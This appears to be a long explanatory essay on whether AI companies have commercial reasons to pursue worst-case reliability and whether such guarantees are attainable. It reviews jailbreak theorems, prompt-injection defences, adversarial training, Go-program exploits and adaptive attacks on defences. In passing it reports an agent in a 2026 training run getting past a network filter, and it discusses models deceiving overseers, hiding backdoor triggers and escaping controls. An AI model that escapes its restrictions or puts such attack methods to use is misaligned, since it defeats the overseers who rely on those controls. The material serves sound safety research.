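Since 2025, companies have had a growing commercial reason to protect agents from instructions that attackers plant in web pages and emails. As Windows on Theory notes, an attack on a simple chatbot usually did no worse than give a user information available elsewhere. An attack on an agent can do real damage, often to the customer who pays for the agent.

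A single customer may not notice how well an agent resists attacks. Suppose one web page in 100,000 carries a hidden instruction that works, and each customer's agent reads 1,000 pages a month. The average customer would suffer a successful attack about once every eight years. But a company with a million customers would see about 10,000 a month and have to deal with the complaints, refunds and press coverage. Companies are therefore likely to pay for this kind of worst-case reliability.

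*Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* offers cybersecurity as a precedent. Lawsuits, regulatory fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff push companies to act, and a large security industry grew as breaches became expensive. The precedent fits planted instructions well because the people harmed can sue or take their business elsewhere. It fits biological weapons less well because most victims would have no dealings with the company and the damage could exceed everything it owns.

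Companies still spend money on preventing such misuse. In 2025, Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, which it requires for models that might substantially help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company might pay for these measures, or for the jailbreak defences Davies described, to protect its reputation, to prepare for regulation or because its staff care about the danger. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies in their study were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, but they left company values out of their analysis because growing financial stakes might weaken those values.

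Voluntary standards can also change when they become inconvenient. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* points out that Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before it announced the ASL-3 protections. The new wording no longer required the company to be able to stop employees from stealing the model's parameters if they had any access to the systems that process them. A thief could then run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was not sure that it was.

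The protection also varied between companies. As far as Greenblatt could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. Their safeguards were much worse. If customers strongly rewarded protection against weapons misuse, the other companies would have had a commercial reason to match Anthropic's safeguards.

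Greenblatt guessed that the AI models of that time, with no safeguards, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, though he did not think the risk was existentially high. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, the harm would be $500 billion a year. That is five times the most the modeled company could lose, so even full liability would give it too little reason to prevent the harm.

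### Legal duties, insurance and delay

A legal duty can reward reliability that customers do not pay for, but it does so by rewarding companies for passing the regulator's test. The EU AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to run safety evaluations, although standards bodies still had to define what this involved when Delaney and colleagues wrote. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to design evaluations that their own systems will pass. Outside evaluators also have a reason to make their tests easy if companies prefer to hire lenient evaluators. A thorough search for a model's worst behaviour gives the company a reason to improve that behaviour, but testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks would only give it a reason to block those.

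Legal duties can also disappear. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the US government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Robustness research can take years, so a company may hesitate to fund it because of a rule that the next government could remove.

Insurance could fill part of the gap in the model. If the $100 billion company had to carry $1 trillion of cover, reducing the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower the expected payout by $90 million. A premium that followed the risk would make that extra nine of reliability worth buying. But the insurer would need to be able to tell a product with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from one ten times safer. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks instead.

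Delaying a release to improve reliability is particularly expensive for a company because its competitors keep selling. Suppose that each extra nine in the model also takes a month, and that each month of delay costs the company $1 billion in sales. The company now buys only one extra nine and releases the product with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. If its customers buy an equivalent product from a competitor in the meantime, society loses little from the delay and still wants the chance to be 1 in 1,000,000, so the gap between what the company chooses and what society wants grows from two nines to four.

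A joint delay would remove much of this cost, which gives companies a reason to ask for coordination. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes a 2026 letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Signing a letter is easy, and the signatories may not accept a limit that hurts their own companies. But they would have had less reason to ask governments for help if the market already rewarded each company for waiting.

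### Harmful aims

Some people expect companies to work on malign failures for commercial reasons too. Wentworth thinks making AI systems do what people actually want is plausibly the hardest part of getting most of the economic value from advanced AI. Others argue that the public will not accept "probably not" when it asks whether a superhuman system might go out of control, so a company that cannot show its system is safe may be unable to release it.

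A narrower version of this argument concerns reward models, which a model in training can learn to exploit. One online commenter treated this as an efficiency problem, since an easily exploited reward model needs many human corrections before it works well. Companies want to reduce that number, and larger models tend to learn more from each correction, so on this view ordinary commercial effort would solve most of the problem. The argument applies only to errors that people notice and correct, so it gives little reassurance about a system that learns to deceive the people giving feedback.

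A customer also cannot tell a safe system from one that will misbehave only when it has an opportunity to do serious harm. Both do the same work until then, so companies cannot charge more for the safe one. Companies do have a reason to remove visible misbehaviour, such as Sydney's threats, but methods that are enough for this may not work on more powerful systems. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* is generally hopeful about commercial incentives, but it lists existential threats from misaligned systems among the dangers that profit alone is unlikely to solve.

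Research published in 2024 reflected these weaker incentives. Of the 80 papers, three dealt mainly with power-seeking tendencies, three with honesty and one with "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. None dealt mainly with controlling models that might be misaligned. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would gain little reputation from early work on power-seeking, since most of the danger lies in future systems. Limiting power-seeking could also make an agent less useful, because it is closely related to the persistence that helps the agent manage a supply chain.

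Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue to have too little incentive to do research in three areas where the companies had published little or nothing: model organisms, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and "safety by design". Safety by design, on which companies had published two papers, includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in a certain way. It is the closest of the study's categories to a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no input in a stated set makes a system violate a stated property.

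## Whether worst-case guarantees are attainable

Premise 4 of the argument is that work on worst-case reliability can succeed. Some people doubt this because they think theorems make a guarantee impossible. Others think a guarantee is possible but would require too much computation or reduce accuracy or usefulness too much. A third group thinks nobody can write down the property to be guaranteed. An engineer can prove that a program never divides by zero because division by zero is exactly defined, but there is no exact definition of manipulating people to use in a similar proof.

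A broad enough claim that worst-case guarantees are impossible is easy to establish. One participant in an online discussion of worst-case thinking cited the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 1,000 inputs, and every possible labelling of the other inputs is equally likely. The 1,000 labels then carry no information about the rest, so no learning method does better than guessing. The participant concluded that researchers have to choose which part of the problem to treat as worst-case, for example an attacker's changes to a photograph, and make milder assumptions about everything else. A researcher whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions likewise expected most such assumptions to make a problem impossible, and thought that the techniques of the time could not make language models fully robust to attack.

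More specific theorems are more informative, because a reader can check whether a real system meets their assumptions.

### Accuracy and robustness in a simple setting

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that high accuracy and resistance to attack can be incompatible. In their setting, a classifier predicts a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features. Each weak feature is random noise whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label, by η.

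With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one points to the correct label only about 51% of the time, but their average does so about 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, a classifier must use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can make all the weak features lean towards the wrong label. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

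According to the theorem, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p) under this attack. For p = 0.95, this upper bound is 19δ.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The 19% limit arises because the classifier cannot tell some attacked inputs from natural ones. Suppose an input's strong feature is +1 while its weak features lean towards −1. This input can arise naturally when the true label is −1 and the strong feature is misleading, which happens in 5% of the cases with that label. An attacker can also produce it when the true label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which happens in 95% of the cases with that label. A classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of the natural cases wrong, so it has to answer −1 at least four times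 out of five. It is then right on at most a fifth of the attacked cases, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

No classifier for this data is both very accurate and robust, because the data's only robust feature is imperfect by design. If p were 1, this strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack, and the theorem would impose no limit. Whether photographs resemble this setting is an empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common assumption that people classify ordinary pictures accurately and robustly, but reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

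A worst-case guarantee is also possible in the same setting. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a simple linear classifier trained in the ordinary way scores above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. If it is trained on the attacked inputs instead, it scores 95% on both. Robustness in this setting therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by about four percentage points, which illustrates the objection that worst-case robustness reduces average-case performance.

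An operator might also want to guarantee something other than accuracy, such as a low rate of wrong answers. Suppose the classifier refers a case to a person whenever the strong feature and the average of the weak ones disagree. On ordinary inputs, it refers about 5% of cases and almost never answers wrongly. Under attack, it answers wrongly only in the 5% of cases where the strong feature was already misleading, whereas a 99% accurate classifier that always answers is wrong at least 81% of the time. However, the attacker can force the first classifier to refer nearly all the other cases, which creates far more work for staff.

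*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found a tradeoff on real photographs. Among the 18 ImageNet models it compared, the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. Tsipras and colleagues found an exception when training data were scarce. On small sets of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, and it reduced accuracy only as the data grew. Neither result shows how large the tradeoff must be, because larger networks and more data have since improved accuracy under attack.

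### Behaviour that training has not removed

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known impossibility result for chatbots. It treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. Before any prompt, the bad source has a weight α, which safety training may have made tiny. Each sentence of the prompt shifts weight toward whichever source was more likely to write it. If an attacker's prompt consists of sentences that the bad source would be much more likely to write, the model's next sentence will probably come from the bad source.

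The number β measures how far apart the two sources are. Each sentence of such a prompt typically multiplies the odds of the bad source by e^β. A prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is then long enough to make the model behave within ε of the bad source, on a scale from −1 for the worst behaviour to +1 for the best.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 by comparing the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open chatbot, with a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. At that value, each hostile sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by nearly 500 million. If the bad source starts with a weight of one in a billion, the formula gives 1.3 sentences for ε = 0.01, so two are enough. If safety training reduces the weight to one in a billion billion, making bad behaviour on ordinary prompts about a billion times rarer, the attacker needs only three.

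Other common protections also help only a little in this framework. If developers put fixed instructions in front of every conversation, the hostile prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In the experiment, a default instruction delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence. Generating n answers and showing only the best adds (log n)/β to the required length, which is about a third of a sentence for 1,000 answers.

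Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing, but the proof also requires the bad source to remain bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. For example, a program that ignores its input and produces a harmful sentence by accident once in a billion replies has a non-zero probability of harmful behaviour, but no prompt can make that behaviour more common. Whether the theorem applies to a real chatbot therefore depends on whether its harmful behaviour is more like a persistent character or a random slip. The experiment favours the persistent character, since Llama 2 turned disagreeable after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. However, the experiment used a copy in place of the bad source, which nobody can extract from the real model, and some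 answers still tried to avoid the behaviour even after the hostile prompt.

The theorem also concerns a model with fixed parameters that always answers. A system that shows the best of n answers will still show a bad one if all n are bad, whereas a separate filter can withhold them all. The proof doesn't cover such a filter, or a program that stops the model from sending money regardless of what it writes. It doesn't show that these measures work either, and a learned filter has weaknesses of its own. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might help in principle, but the formula gives a length that is sufficient for the attacker, and shorter prompts may also work.

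### The difficulty of checking a system

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that alignment through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao supports this with five groups of theorems, and reported that a computer check of the core ones was still in progress. The group most relevant to guarantees concerns how hard it is to check whether a system is safe.

Suppose a system receives m bits of input, and a tester wants to know whether any input makes it do something unsafe. Finding one such input settles the question, but confirming that there is none may mean trying all 2^m possibilities, which for 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second. To argue that no shortcut works in general, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that acts safely exactly when the input bits, used as the variables' values, make the formula true. Anyone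 with a fast method for checking every such system could quickly decide whether any given formula is always true. That problem is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for solving it.

This part of the paper makes a standard argument that applies to a strict worst-case guarantee, but it does not cover systems designed to be easy to check. Suppose a short program sits between a model and a bank's payment system and blocks every payment above $100. A proof that no larger payment goes through has to examine only the short program, however complicated the model is. Yao also proves that someone could use cryptography to hide a trigger in a model, so that checking the model remains hard after any safety training that preserves its abilities. The $100 limit would hold for that model too. A system that is hard to check is also not necessarily unsafe.

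Yao claims that the difficulty persists when people tolerate a small failure rate, such as one in a billion, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. For 30 bits, 2^−30 is slightly less than one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply to that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more. With fewer bits, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all. A 1,000-character prompt has about 8,000 bits, so the theorem covers only tolerances below 2^−8,000. However, a tolerated failure rate is still an average and gives no protection against attackers.

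Another theorem states that safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible networks, so training would never find one. The proof appears to be mistaken. It relies on the safety margin changing continuously with the network's parameters. But if a network's margin is larger than required, continuity means that all sufficiently similar networks are safe too, and together they occupy some volume. Yao's own simulation also suggests that the volume is not zero, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

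Yao's argument about specification is stronger. People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot list, but a proof of safety requires an exact list of what counts as unsafe. Yao compares proving safety without one to asking an auditor to certify that a company obeys "the law" without saying which country's. This makes safety difficult to prove, but a trained system could still be safe, because a model can learn a concept from examples without a definition, as people do.

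### Christiano's three routes

Although Christiano considered a guarantee against malign failures very hard to get, he saw three ways to approach one.

One approach to worst-case guarantees is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe. Some failures may be too hard for the adversary to find. Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. An adversary that looks for failures one after another would then find the first 15 within a day and the first 23 within a year. With a thousand times as much computing power, it would find only about ten more. Because the real world is far more complex than any training procedure, he expected many kinds of failure that the adversary had missed to occur there.

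He therefore wanted to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could show it the model's internal workings, or let it alter some of the model's internal calculations as well as the inputs. The adversary misses real failures if it has too little control over those calculations, but if it has too much, it can force a catastrophe that no real input would cause. Developers could also count the adversary as successful if it gets the model to reason in a way that might lead to catastrophe elsewhere. For example, a model that plans how to hide a file from its overseers in a test would fail even if hiding that file did no harm.

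Verification aims for a certified guarantee. Christiano saw two obstacles, the complexity of the model and the lack of a specification. To handle the complexity, a verifier can replace the exact calculation with a simpler one that allows outputs the model can't produce. Suppose a network calculates the same quantity twice and subtracts one result from the other, so the answer is always 0. If the verifier uses only the fact that each quantity lies between 0 and 1, it concludes that the answer lies between −1 and 1. This proves that the answer never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.5. Simplified proofs therefore work best for properties that a model satisfies by a wide margin, and Christiano suggested training models to be easy to verify.

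To specify what a verifier should check, Christiano proposed using a model of the overseer. If a slow but trusted model can judge whether an action is catastrophic, a verifier could prove that a faster model never takes an action the slow one would judge catastrophic. The main question is then where the trusted model comes from. Christiano thought developers might begin with a narrow range of questions or a weak model, for which guarantees are easier, and then use amplification to build stronger overseers.

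The third route is transparency, or looking inside the model to learn when it would fail. Christiano expected it to suit malign failures best, because their causes must already be active during training. But if developers repeatedly use transparency to find harmful tendencies and train them away, only the tendencies they can't recognise may remain. He thought that a team without great faith in its methods should treat one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. A later proposal combined transparency with adversarial training. Its author argued that progress on transparency was the key to any guarantee, and wanted to separate a model's picture of the world from its goals and planning methods.

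In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah doubted that any of the three techniques could provide a guarantee. He accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but did not see how anyone would know that it had. He thought the lack of a specification would probably rule out verification unless researchers combined it with other methods. Transparency seemed to him to add safety without a guarantee, since nobody could be sure that it revealed every kind of failure in a form people understand.

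Shah then questioned using an overseer as the specification, because he thought verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to a specification, while consulting an overseer takes many resources. Christiano answered that an overseer somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the resources needed for verification. Shah replied that verification might require orders of magnitude more consultations than training, and that the gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano said this need not be so when the property is easy to satisfy and the model's task is hard. Avoiding catastrophe may be easy in this sense, since a model with random parameters does nothing catastrophic, and nearly all of a capable model's training goes into its task. Shah agreed that the resources required were not a clear obstruction, but he kept his other doubts, including whether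 anyone could ever give a strong argument that the worst case was covered.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is optimistic about all three routes, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, are not.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

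Suppose an AI system controls a diabetic's insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification sets a minimum blood sugar level. The verifier proves that the system's doses would take a patient below that level at most once in a million days. If a patient reacts to insulin in a way the equations leave out, the proof remains valid, but the patient may still be harmed.

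Critics object mainly to this dependence on the world model. If there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, a proof that the failure rate is at most one in a million supports an overall claim of only about one in 100. Improving the proof to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Scientists have good equations for some physical systems, such as aircraft, but nothing comparable for how a city would respond to a false rumour or which unfamiliar molecules are toxic. The most worrying failures tend to occur in these less understood areas.

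Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. If it allows for a wide range of possible reactions to insulin, the proof covers all of them, though the pump will be more cautious. They can also avoid verifying an enormous network by checking its actions one at a time. The AI system proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a small, trusted program checks the proof before anything happens. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the system can't find a proof, it does nothing, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

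Early proofs about artificial neural networks covered narrow properties. Reluplex, a method published in 2017, could verify properties of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Yao accepts that the method has promise on specific, limited problems. The properties it verified are easy to write down, for example that the network must warn the pilot when another plane is close and straight ahead. Nobody has a comparable statement of everything people want from a general-purpose chatbot.

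Proofs about the software around a model avoid some of this difficulty. In 2025 researchers from Google and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, a design that protects an AI agent from instructions hidden in emails and web pages. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted content and can return information but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before anything leaves the system. A hidden instruction to forward the user's messages therefore cannot add a step to the program, even if it misleads the second model.

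The guarantee doesn't stop a dishonest web page from giving the agent a false price, which may lead it to buy the wrong ticket. Somebody also has to write the rules, and the protected agent completed fewer tasks than an unprotected one. The proof assumes that the surrounding software works as described. A restriction also covers only the channels its designers thought of, as when the agent in OpenAI's September 2026 training run got past a network filter.

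### A narrower target

Almost nobody in this debate expects a universal guarantee that a system never does anything bad on any input, and Christiano explicitly did not ask for one. A narrower target could cover only malign failures, only the attackers described in a stated threat model, and only up to a stated probability. It could also apply to the whole system, including filters and restrictions, instead of the model alone. One participant in the discussion of worst-case thinking hoped that a robot not deliberately murdering its owner was a sensible worst-case goal, but admitted that it was still unknown whether this was feasible.

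The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to guarantees against dangerous failures. It concerns mistaken labels, which are benign failures, and shows a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on a task where the available evidence is ambiguous. A plain request for help with a weapon isn't ambiguous in that way. But some requests are ambiguous, and an attacker can disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one that many people send. A similar trade-off then arises, because a model that refuses the disguised request also has to refuse the honest ones.

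Wolf and colleagues' result threatens the narrower target more. If a model contains a persistent harmful character with any weight, a short prompt can bring it out, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts gives little protection. A stated failure probability helps only if it is the probability under attack. But the theorem assumes that the harmful character exists and doesn't show that training must leave one behind, although Wolf and colleagues think that realistic training on ordinary text will. Christiano's target amounts to removing the character, or at least ensuring that it never acts catastrophically. A company could also accept that the character remains and restrict what the whole system can do.

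Yao's proof about checking applies to malign failures as much as to any others if developers insist on certainty about an arbitrary model. It does not apply when a simple program enforces the system's restrictions, and it has little bearing on guarantees that allow a stated probability of failure above the proof's tiny threshold.

The problem of specification also affects the narrower target, but to varying degrees. Forbidden actions are often easy to specify, for example that an agent may not delete backups, spend more than $100 or write to other computers. Such limits can be enforced whatever the model's aims are. They don't cover harm done through permitted actions, such as an email that persuades an employee to delete the backups. Ruling this out would require a definition of manipulation, or an overseer able to recognise it. The guarantees that are easiest to prove therefore restrict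 an agent most, and as companies give agents more freedom, a larger share of the possible harm falls outside them.

A developer can combine guarantees of this kind with weaker evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could present a structured argument that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest such argument is that a system is unable to cause one. For more capable systems, the company can argue that its controls are strong enough to contain them. At least one large developer has planned its defences along these lines, with robust training to make the model safer and monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the training fails.

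An argument that multiplies failure probabilities needs an estimate for each part and some reason to think that the parts fail independently. If a model has a 1% chance of being malign, and a malign model has a 1% chance of defeating the controls, the overall chance is one in 10,000. The second figure must apply to a model that is actively trying to escape, so a low rate of accidental escapes is no evidence for it. Proofs about the controls are most valuable here because they hold however hard the model tries, as long as their assumptions about the surrounding world are right.

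## What attempts at worst-case reliability have achieved

Premise 4, that work on worst-case reliability can succeed, also depends on how practical attempts have gone. The longest record comes from image classifiers, which researchers have attacked under the same rules since 2017, so results from different years are comparable.

### Image classifiers

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attacker might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because it counts an image only if somebody has proved that no allowed change would make the network mislabel it.

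In tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Madry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network under this rule in 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule with far more computation and a large supply of artificial training images. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a network so that it would be easy to prove things about its behaviour.

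Other researchers limit the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classified many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returned the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

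σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84% it is about 1, so the answer is safe against changes of total size up to about 0.5. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and so cannot change the labels of very many of them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, added a model that removes the noise before the classifier sees the image.

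| Year | Photographs | Allowed change | Evidence | Correct when unaltered | Correct in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Attack | 87% | 46% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Attack | 94% | 74% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Proof | 52% | 35% |
| 2019 | ImageNet | Total size 0.5 | Proof | 67% | 49% |
| 2022 | ImageNet | Total size 0.5 | Proof | 83% | 71% |

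Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by 28 percentage points in seven years, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose with it. Some of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test, because some attacks make a picture look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people score only about 90% on the attacked photographs for this reason, which is about 16 points above the 2024 network.

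Guarantees proved under the same rule are much weaker. Few users would accept the 2022 network with 35% certified accuracy, because it mislabels almost half of unaltered photographs, about eight times as many as the 2024 network does.

The ImageNet proofs improved a great deal in three years, and much of the gain came from general progress in AI models. Carlini and colleagues combined an existing noise-removal model with an existing classifier and retrained neither. Better models made the smoothing method more effective, but no amount of accuracy would have produced the proofs without it. This is consistent with Premise 3, which holds that good average performance does not bring worst-case reliability with it.

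The guarantee covers only small changes. A change of total size 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, alters each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Cohen and colleagues also classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it.

### Redwood's story filter

An attacker who writes text has no such limit on what to change. Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a language task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a project that Christiano had proposed. One language model added a sentence to three-sentence excerpts from amateur fiction. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

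The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as harmless, which gave about 1,500 training examples. In the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 reworded these into about 12,500 more. In the third, contractors produced about 4,900 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

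| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary passages | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often people preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones | 49.3% | 49.4% |

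The filter lowered quality very little in ordinary use, since a preference rate of 50% would mean no loss at all. It also missed very few injuries, even before any adversarial training, because it rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. This strict threshold threw away a quarter of the harmless sentences, which did not matter because the first model could always write another. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether such a strict threshold would work as well in other tasks, and a chatbot that refused a quarter of reasonable questions would soon lose its users.

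Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure. The team later said that its first public announcement of this result had been too positive, because the training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly chosen passages or eliminated egregious failures. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a team member produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

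The team blamed this partly on its own choices. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks. When the team later set the threshold at 50%, the classifier still labeled over 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages harmless, although about two-thirds of them described injuries. The team had also told contractors to push the score as low as they could, so most of them wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that a character's father had died earlier. Because the team updated the classifier only once during the last round, contractors kept reusing tricks that worked. The classifier may have learned to spot those tricks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

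Most of the failures were benign in Christiano's sense. When a small model misses an injury because it misreads a sentence, it makes a mistake that a larger model would make less often. The project therefore gives little evidence about whether adversarial training can remove malign failures, though it does show that a careful team with paid attackers can miss its target by a wide margin on a seemingly simple task. The team concluded that future tests should use harms that take competence to cause, so that a weak model would almost never fail and a strong one could learn not to.

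### Go programs

The best Go programs play far better than any person, so lack of ability cannot explain their failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a project that included FAR AI, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not read its parameters.

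Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo moved without looking ahead, the adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

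This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

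The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a strong player, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it began winning again, in 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using later versions of KataGo and two programs of their own.

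| Program | Preparation against the ring trick | Wins for a newly trained adversary | Look-ahead steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice from newer attacks as well | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Practice against each new adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
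| New program with a different type of network | None | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round experiment, each version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just faced, and it kept beating the older ones. But each new adversary found a variant of the ring that the program handled badly. The variants look much alike to a human player, and a beginner can learn to avoid all of them from a short explanation.

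The nine rounds made the program harder to beat. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program looked ahead 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096 steps, a depth at which the original KataGo had lost nearly every game. The final adversary from the nine rounds, trained with 26% of the program's computation, still won 42% of games at the greatest depth.

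Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was either self-play training or deep learning in general. They also found an unrelated trick that got the December 2023 version to give away two stones. Using it, they won 91% of games against that version at 512 steps.

Worst-case reliability should be relatively easy to achieve in Go because there are only a few hundred legal moves per turn, every game is already played against an opponent, and avoiding traps doesn't weaken a player's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues infer that more open-ended systems will be even harder to protect.

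Go may be harder to defend than a chatbot in some respects. A Go program must answer every position, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request or pass it to a person. The adversary could also practise for as long as it liked against a program that never changed, while a company can ban an account or update its model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adjust during an attack. They also found that, over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist known ones. Faster ways of finding attacks might therefore help defenders most.

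### Testing against attackers who adapt

Researchers who publish a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences for language models. They succeeded in over 90% of trials against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

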